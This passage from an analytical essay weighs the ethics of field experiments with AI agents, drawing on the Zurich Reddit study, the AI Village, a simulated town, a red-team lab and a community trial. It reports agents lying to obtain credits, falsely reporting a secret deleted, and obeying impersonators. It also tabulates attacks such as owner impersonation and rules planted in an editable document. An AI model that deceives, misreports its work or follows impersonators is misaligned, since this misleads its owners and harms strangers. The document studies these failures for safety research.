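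Ho (2025) reports that the experiment was one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the project in 2024. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee told the researchers that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not legally binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It declined to block publication, saying that the project yielded important insights and that risks such as trauma were minimal.

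The university may have been right about trauma, but many critics were concerned about a different harm. Sarah Gilbert, research director at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, argued that the study had damaged the forum itself, because its members could no longer trust that they were talking to people. The moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated members and hadn't asked first, and said they were happy to help researchers who did ask.

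Some Retraction Watch readers sided with the researchers. One thought the study had only exposed trust that was already misplaced. Another came close to the marginal-risk argument, suggesting that the team could have justified the study by showing that the forum was already full of equally bad automated manipulation, in which case the experiment wouldn't have added much harm.

A commenter gave that reader a good reply. Even if asking each user would have ruined the study, the researchers could have asked the moderators. The commenter also cited the ethicist Sissela Bok's idea that people can consent to a type of secret without learning the details. The forum's members could have decided in advance whether to permit some kinds of deceptive study. They would probably have refused, but expecting a refusal is not a reason to avoid asking. The commenter objected especially to the idea that outsiders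 could decide a community was so rotten that its rules no longer deserved respect.

The objection about consent doesn't depend on how much manipulation the forum already contained. If there was already a lot, an experiment may make people only slightly worse off, but that doesn't mean they agreed to it. If anything, people who already receive many unwanted AI messages have more reason to want a say in whether they get another.

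Reddit banned the accounts and prepared formal legal demands. Ben Lee, the company's top lawyer, called the project "deeply wrong", both morally and legally, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The researchers then decided not to publish, which removed much of the benefit they had said outweighed the risks. An experiment that angers its subjects may therefore teach less than its designers expected, and estimates of its value should allow for this.

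The Zurich case is much worse than the Village's emails. The note to Pike identified its sender as an AI system, whereas the Zurich accounts invented traumatic experiences to influence people who thought they were talking to a human. But in both cases, the people responsible chose a measure of harm that omitted what others minded most. Even some of the Zurich study's harshest critics still support experiments. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, by Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, calls the study unethical but, as its title suggests, defends experiments that are open and serve the public.

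### Whether critics apply a double standard

Supporters could suspect that people simply dislike experiments. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) provides some evidence for this from 16 studies covering nine domains, with 5,873 participants from three populations. According to Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, participants read about a leader who was trying to achieve some goal. The leader gave everyone policy A, gave everyone policy B, or ran an experiment to compare the two before choosing. Each participant was randomly assigned just one of these decisions and rated how appropriate it was.

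People often approved of either policy for everyone but disapproved of an experiment comparing the two. The team's summary, which Collins quotes in *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?*, adds that this happened even when there was no reason to prefer one policy, and even when both policies and the experiment treated people unequally and at random. The latter suggests that participants weren't just objecting to unequal treatment.

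Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Experimentation Aversion*. In their own research, people disliked a company's experiment no more than the worse of its two policies. They also identified a problem in Meyer and colleagues' statistics. They tested seven of the original nine scenarios with the problem corrected, and the aversion disappeared in all seven.

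Suppose half the public loves policy A and hates policy B, and the other half feels the opposite. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5, each person gives an experiment comparing the two policies the same rating as the policy they like less.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Experiment with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the public | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Second half of the public | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 1 |

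Each person hates one of the policies and dislikes the experiment no more than that policy, but the averages make it look as if people accept both policies and reject only the experiment. Studies in which each person rates only one option can't distinguish these two cases from the averages alone.

Meyer and her co-authors stood by their claim. In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) again concluded that people can object to an experiment despite approving of everything in it. Some people probably have this aversion in some situations, but it would be rash to assume that it explains most criticism of experiments.

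Even if the aversion were common, it would have limited relevance to field experiments with AI agents. In Meyer and colleagues' scenarios, everyone would have received one of the two policies anyway, so the experiment added only a comparison. The closest equivalent would be a company testing two acceptable versions of an approval prompt, each on half its customers. The app that Kapoor and colleagues sent through Apple's review is a looser match, since developers already submit apps written with AI. But when researchers give an agent an email account and an open-ended goal, strangers receive messages they would not otherwise have received. Such an experiment does not compare two accepted policies, and it is reasonable to object to the messages themselves.

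Critics would be applying a double standard only if they accepted the same behaviour from companies, and many of them don't. Pike's angry post attacked the whole AI industry for its spending and its effects on society and the environment. OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were using a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView's content, without experimenting on the forum's members. The moderators compared this favourably with the Zurich study. They seem to have cared about what was done to their members, regardless of whether a company or a university did it.

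Supporters of the Village can still fairly object that it gets more attention than commercial agents do. People know whom to blame for the Village's emails, whereas a commercial agent's owner may never hear a complaint. That is a reason to scrutinise companies more closely, but it doesn't make the Village's unwanted emails any better for the people who receive them.

### Who reviews the risk and who pays for the harm

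Researchers who run a field experiment choose to create a risk. Companies that sell agents make the same choice on a far larger scale and earn money from it. This is a good reason for regulators to concentrate on companies, but it doesn't excuse the researchers, even if the companies are more to blame. Parfit gives the example of two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changes the outcome, given what the other does, but both act wrongly.

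Researchers also have less excuse than companies for being surprised. A company can sometimes say that it did not expect customers to use its product in a certain way, but researchers who deploy agents to discover behaviour nobody has predicted know that something unexpected may happen, and should prepare for it.

Neither field experiments nor commercial deployments get much independent review. At Anthropic, internal experts assess the catastrophic risks, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The February policy requires outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that the public can't judge its conclusions. By July, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could also request one. This process doesn't cover an agent that only bothers strangers, because the policy deals only with catastrophes.

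At the AI Village, the staff who want to see what the agents do also decide which messages are worth a stranger's time. In the reply that Willison published, Binksmith does not mention any outside ethics review. University researchers usually have an ethics committee, but the one in Zurich could only advise. A useful reviewer would have to be independent of the team and able to stop the experiment, and none of these arrangements clearly provides both.

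Compensation is even less developed. Anthropic's governance commitments cover internal reporting, audits and protection for whistleblowers, but not payments to outsiders. Binksmith's reply offers an explanation and a change of instructions. In the Zurich case, Ho reports that Lee did not immediately respond when asked what Reddit's legal demands might involve, so it is unclear whether Reddit's users stood to receive anything.

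A business that suffers a break-in can consider suing, but nobody will sue over a minute lost to an unwanted email. Parfit argues that it made sense in small communities to treat an act as harmless if nobody had grounds for a serious complaint, but that this fails when one person can slightly affect thousands of others. Compensating people for such small harms is impractical, so a team has to prevent them, for example by limiting how many strangers its agents can contact.

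Companies can pay for larger harms out of their revenue, but a non-profit that spends about $10,000 a month probably couldn't cover even one serious break-in. It could buy insurance, if an insurer would offer it, or ask its donors to set money aside before the agents start. If nobody is willing to cover the possible damage, the team should give its agents fewer permissions, since otherwise strangers would bear the cost.

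## Whether safer sources could teach the same things

A team that cannot accept the damage its agents might do could study them in a setting where they can do less harm. The claim that, without field experiments, society would learn about agents only from uncontrolled deployment is true only if no safer source offers the same lessons. Researchers have studied agents in simulated towns, in laboratories with real email accounts, and in field studies whose participants signed up. Companies also hold a great deal of data on how customers use agents, though outsiders see little of it.

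### A simulated town

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of a simulated town with more than 40 locations, where agents could talk, trade, write blog posts and vote on rules. Each copy had ten agents and was planned to last 15 days, which the paper describes both as real time and as simulated time. Four copies each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four models. The copies otherwise started out the same, with rules against theft, violence, arson and deception, and more than 120 tools. Agents that ran out of energy died, and the others could also vote to delete an agent.

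| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Kept rising for all 15 days | Moderate, with real dissent |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | Many, mainly violence and arson | Little |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | None |
| All four mixed | 3 | 237, levelling off after a fast start | The most votes, close to evenly split |

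The Claude town had the most confirmed lies, even though it looks like the safest. The town's records prove that an agent deceived the others in 18 cases, mostly when appealing for credits. Typically, the agent claimed that it had no credits left and was about to shut down, while the ledger showed that it still had some.

That ledger is a major advantage of simulation. The team first had a language model search the logs for deception, then checked each result against the town's records. Of 28 suspected lies in the mixed town, only 12 were confirmed. Some of the others were truthful reports of a theft or a fire. Anyone who uses a model to search the AI Village's transcripts for false claims will probably get similar false alarms, and will often have no ledger to check them against.

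Akkil and colleagues also argue that an agent's behaviour depends on the other agents around it. Crimes made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. The claim is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 216 of its 237 crimes, while the third committed three. If agents on the same model can differ that much, one run with ten agents can't show how much the other agents influenced them. The team ran each town several times and says the broad pattern held, but reports detailed figures for only one run of each. It also used the developers' cheaper models, and all its members work for Emergence AI, which built the platform.

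It is unclear how much of this carries over to real services. The town offers arson as one of its tools, and an agent may treat it as a move in a game. The crime rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the same models would harm somebody through a Gmail account. Lying to get resources seems more likely to carry over, because real agents have everything they need to do it. Agents also sometimes mistake the real world for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did when it published a malicious software package, so what they are willing to do in simulations also matters in the real world.

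Simulations may be most useful for testing safeguards. Akkil and colleagues distinguish between telling an agent not to do something and building software that prevents it. In their simulated town, an agent can vote only when it is at the town hall, regardless of where it claims to be. In a simulation with invented recipients, AI Digest could compare its approval step, which is only an instruction, with a software block and count the unapproved messages that get through each.

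Outsiders can check much of this work because the team has released its prompts, settings and logs. But the town has no human residents, so nobody can be annoyed by an agent or block one.

### A laboratory with real email

The agents in Shapira and colleagues' experiment had real email accounts and command lines, but most of the people they dealt with were researchers trying to make them fail. The team wanted to show that certain failures can happen, which one example is enough to do, and did not try to estimate how often they happen. Ten of the eleven main case studies come from the two-week experiment, and the team ran the last one afterwards.

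| What people tried | What happened |
|---|---|
| Asking an agent to keep a secret from its owner | It wiped its own email set-up, but the secret stayed on the email provider's server |
| Giving orders without being the owner | Agents obeyed most of them, and one handed over records of 124 emails |
| Asking for private details indirectly | An agent refused to give out a social security number, then forwarded the whole email containing it |
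| Starting an endless conversation | Two agents wrote to each other for at least nine days |
| Sending large attachments | About ten emails overwhelmed the mail server, and the agent did not warn its owner |
| Raising topics sensitive in China | The Chinese company behind the model repeatedly cut off the agent's answers with an "unknown error" |
| Making an agent feel guilty | It had named researchers in public, and made ever larger concessions until it agreed to leave the server |
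| Posing as the owner | In a new private channel, an agent believed a changed display name and deleted its own files |
| Asking one agent to teach another | They worked out together how to download research papers |
| Planting rules in a document that an outsider could edit | An agent tried to shut down other agents and removed people from the chat server |
| Posing as the owner to spread a false accusation | An agent emailed it to its whole contact list |

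Five other attempts failed. Agents refused to forge a sender's address or to alter stored emails directly, and one ignored commands hidden in images and encoded text. One agent warned another that the same researcher was asking both for suspicious favours, and the second agent became more careful. In the fifth attempt, a researcher wrote to two agents claiming that someone had stolen their owner's accounts. They rightly disbelieved this, but they checked it by messaging the account that was supposedly stolen.

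The lab reproduced at least one of the Village's problems without involving a charity. The agent that wiped its email set-up reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the email on the provider's website. This resembles the Village agents' false claims about Heifer International, except that the person misled in the lab could check the mailbox. Researchers can therefore learn a lot about agents' false reports without letting agents write to strangers.

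The case studies are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would run into such problems. Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, and the team did not record every failed attempt. Unlike the researchers, most customers aren't trying to break their agent. Because people prompted most of what the agents did, the experiment also provides little evidence about what agents do when left alone, which is the Village's main subject.

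Some of the agents' activity also reached beyond the lab. In a post on the social network Moltbook about its first week, one agent named six researchers without asking them. Acquaintances of the team later noticed that another agent had put the first agent on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. In the last case study, an accusation stayed off Moltbook only because the agent's account had been suspended for an unrelated reason. The team could have run most of the case studies with Moltbook disconnected and outgoing mail held for review. It did publish the full log of the chat server, so outsiders can see far more of this experiment than of almost any commercial deployment.

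### A village whose residents signed up

Edge Esmeralda is a month-long event in Northern California where hundreds of people live together and take part in talks, workshops and shared meals. In June 2026, Edge City, which organises the event, and Cosmos Institute offered a personal agent to everyone staying more than a day. The agents could read the event calendar, reply to invitations, look for people their owner might like to meet, and negotiate introductions with other agents. People used 239 of these personal agents.

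The agents helped people find dinner and remember talks, but their matchmaking better shows what happens when many agents share a community. They identified 9,688 possible connections and suggested 572 of them to people, and 147 led to a conversation. For these successful matches, the agents typically negotiated for 4.9 seconds, while it took about 20 hours after a match was discovered for both people to say yes.

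That gap caused some of the trouble. After a single talk, four or five people asked to meet one participant, and arranging the meetings became a burden. The agents also used up a shared supply of computing credits. Each agent could be doing what its owner wanted while the group as a whole ran out of credits or attention. A simulated town might show the credits running out, but finding out when people tire of introductions requires real people.

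Residents also let AI personas distribute a community fund. Through a system called Simocracy, 82 personas assessed 35 proposals and allocated $10,000, including money for a sauna and a bucket hat made from recycled fishing nets. The people whom the personas represented did not confirm the final allocation. One owner said their persona voted much as they would have, and another had to correct a vote. This was a low-risk way to discover that such a system needs a confirmation step, since the worst likely outcome was funding an unpopular project.

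The people most exposed had chosen to take part, but had not necessarily agreed to be research subjects. The organisers mention neither an ethics review nor a research consent form in their account. About 4% of the wishes people confided to their agents concerned sensitive matters such as grief or identity. Some agents also invented personal details about their owners or credited them with ideas they had never had.

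The organisers report no harm to outsiders but don't say whether anyone checked. Serious harm seems unlikely, because the agents' main jobs concerned the village's own calendar, residents and money. However, the agents also had hundreds of other built-in skills and did a lot of work that nobody had directly asked for. They processed 17.5 billion tokens, or about 3.6 million for each of the 4,866 recorded messages from participants. Some of that was probably software rereading the same long prompts, but checking for harm to outsiders would require the agents' logs as well as the participants' messages.

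Outsiders can see the project's code, but they learn about the results mostly from the organisers, who are looking for partners and funding for the next round. The first round had no comparison group. In the next one, the organisers want to compare activities led by people, activities led by agents with human approval, and a mixture of the two. That would be much better evidence, but it would still come from people who enjoy trying new technology, and they are probably more forgiving of an agent's mistakes than a stranger who receives an unexpected email.

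### What companies and regulators can see

Companies that sell agents have by far the most data. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy drew on nearly a million actions by customers' agents, a number no experiment could match. Company records are therefore the best source on rare failures, but they usually cover only the action itself. A company can see that an agent sent an email, but probably not whether the recipient believed it or spent an hour checking a false claim. Outsiders see only the summaries the company chooses to publish.

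Staged releases let a company try a new permission on some customers before giving it to the rest. Anthropic introduced auto mode this way, which amounts to a field experiment with paying customers. A staged release protects outsiders only if the company looks for harm to them as well as to its customers, and is willing to stop the release.

Reporting laws cover only severe events. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption to critical infrastructure, to the AI Office. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit when it takes effect in January 2027.

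None of these laws would have required a report about the Village's 300 emails, or presumably about the database that Replit's agent deleted. They also apply only to the companies that develop the models, so a hobbyist who builds an agent on somebody else's model doesn't have to report anything. The reports mainly inform officials. California keeps them confidential and will publish an anonymised summary once a year. They could help a government notice a developing disaster, but they won't show how often agents bother strangers.

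### How uncontrolled deployment is

Staufer and colleagues' index of 30 agent products is the best available evidence on whether such products are "uncontrolled". Most have some documented controls. Twenty have a way to pause or stop the agent, and several browser agents and coding tools ask for approval before risky steps such as making payments or running commands. Eighteen have a programme for reporting security flaws.

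Other products offer much less oversight. Users of Perplexity's Comet or Browser Use can't easily step in after giving the agent a task until it has finished. Four products that act on their own have no documented way to stop them. Twelve either provide no monitoring of use or only tell users when they reach a usage limit. Many business agents start work when an email arrives or a record changes, with no person involved at that point.

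Outsiders can verify very little of this. Companies have published no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the 30 products, and there is no public information about testing by anyone else for 23. Even among the 13 products with the highest levels of autonomy, nine have no disclosed safety evaluation of the agent, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. Tests of the underlying model can't fill this gap because critical behaviour also comes from an agent's planning, tools and memory, as the index's lead author, Leon Staufer, explains in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

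Some companies disclose far more than others. The researchers found information on all eight of their safety topics for Claude Code, but on only one for the products of Moonshot AI and Manus. Some companies have probably disclosed more since the index's cut-off at the end of 2025.

It also helps to know who controls each part of an agent. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot, which lets businesses build their own agents from templates. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and its customers can't inspect the model. Each may assume the other has checked for problems.

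The largest developers therefore do control their main products, though mostly in private, so "uncontrolled" is too strong a word for them. It fits better for agents that people assemble themselves, especially with OpenClaw, which is not in the index. Supporters of open-world study would have a better argument if they said that deployment is poorly disclosed. A company can keep what it learns from its customers' accidents private, whereas AI Digest publishes its transcripts.

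Supporters may even overestimate how much society learns from deployment. Most of the products don't disclose by default that they are AI. Six make their web traffic look like that of an ordinary person using Chrome, and only seven publish stable details that would let a website identify the agent. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm their source. Someone harmed by one of the other agents may never find out that an agent was responsible, in which case nobody learns from the accident.

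### Which questions still need strangers

Most questions about what agents will do can be studied without involving anyone who hasn't agreed to take part. Laboratory tests can show whether agents obey the wrong person, misreport their work or leave programs running forever. Simulations are suited to studying how groups of agents influence one another and whether a safeguard holds. Neither can establish how often rare failures happen in ordinary use; measuring that requires company records.

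AI Digest could have studied even the Village's best-known problem, unwanted outreach, with fewer strangers involved. It could have held every outgoing email on its own server and seen how many people the agents would write to and what they would claim. Its approval step now does something similar. Each draft that an agent submits shows whom it wanted to contact and why, even if staff reject it. Researchers might learn more about unwanted outreach from a published collection of rejected drafts than from the few dozen emails that reached someone in 2025.

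Holding the emails back would not have shown how people react to them. AI Digest's staff had read many of their agents' messages and still didn't expect the anger that followed the note to Rob Pike. A volunteer who has agreed to receive messages from agents can't be surprised in the same way. Warning people in advance also weakens tests of defences that depend on somebody being alert. If the maintainer who turned down malicious code in the UK AI Security Institute's test had known about the test, the refusal would have been much weaker evidence that such defences work.

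Researchers can ask institutions for permission more easily than individuals. Companies already hire people to try to break into their systems without warning most of the staff, and an app store could agree to something similar. Apple's management could allow researchers to submit a certain number of apps made by agents over the next year, without telling the reviewers which ones they are, so that the reviewers behave normally. Kapoor and colleagues' app experiment might have taught just as much this way. A charity or a newspaper could make a similar arrangement for emails. Some institutions would refuse, and those that accepted might be better prepared than the rest, so the results would be somewhat too reassuring.

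Commercial agents already provide some evidence about strangers' reactions. Scott Shambaugh wrote about the agent that attacked him, and Bruce Schneier published the emails he received. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Staufer and colleagues cite this as an example of the conflict between agents and the websites they visit. But these people and companies all noticed an agent and had the means to object. Nobody knows how many others believed an agent's false claim or deleted its message without thinking about it.

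A field experiment could fill this gap, because the team has a list of everyone its agents contacted and can count the people who never complained. This is probably the best remaining reason to let agents write to strangers. It supports a small study with human approval of each message, a clear label saying that an AI wrote it, and a limit on the number of recipients. The label would change how people react, so the study couldn't measure responses to agents that pass as human. Measuring those would require deceiving people, as the Zurich researchers did.

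Researchers sometimes can't tell in advance whom an experiment will affect, so they can't ask for permission. Shapira and colleagues could not have predicted that an unknown agent would accuse theirs of theft, so they could not have asked that agent's owner. Such encounters will become more common as more agents meet on public websites, and a closed study can include only the agents its designers thought of. An open experiment might find some of these problems early, but it could often do so by letting its agents read public websites and reply to other agents, without letting them contact people who haven't written first.
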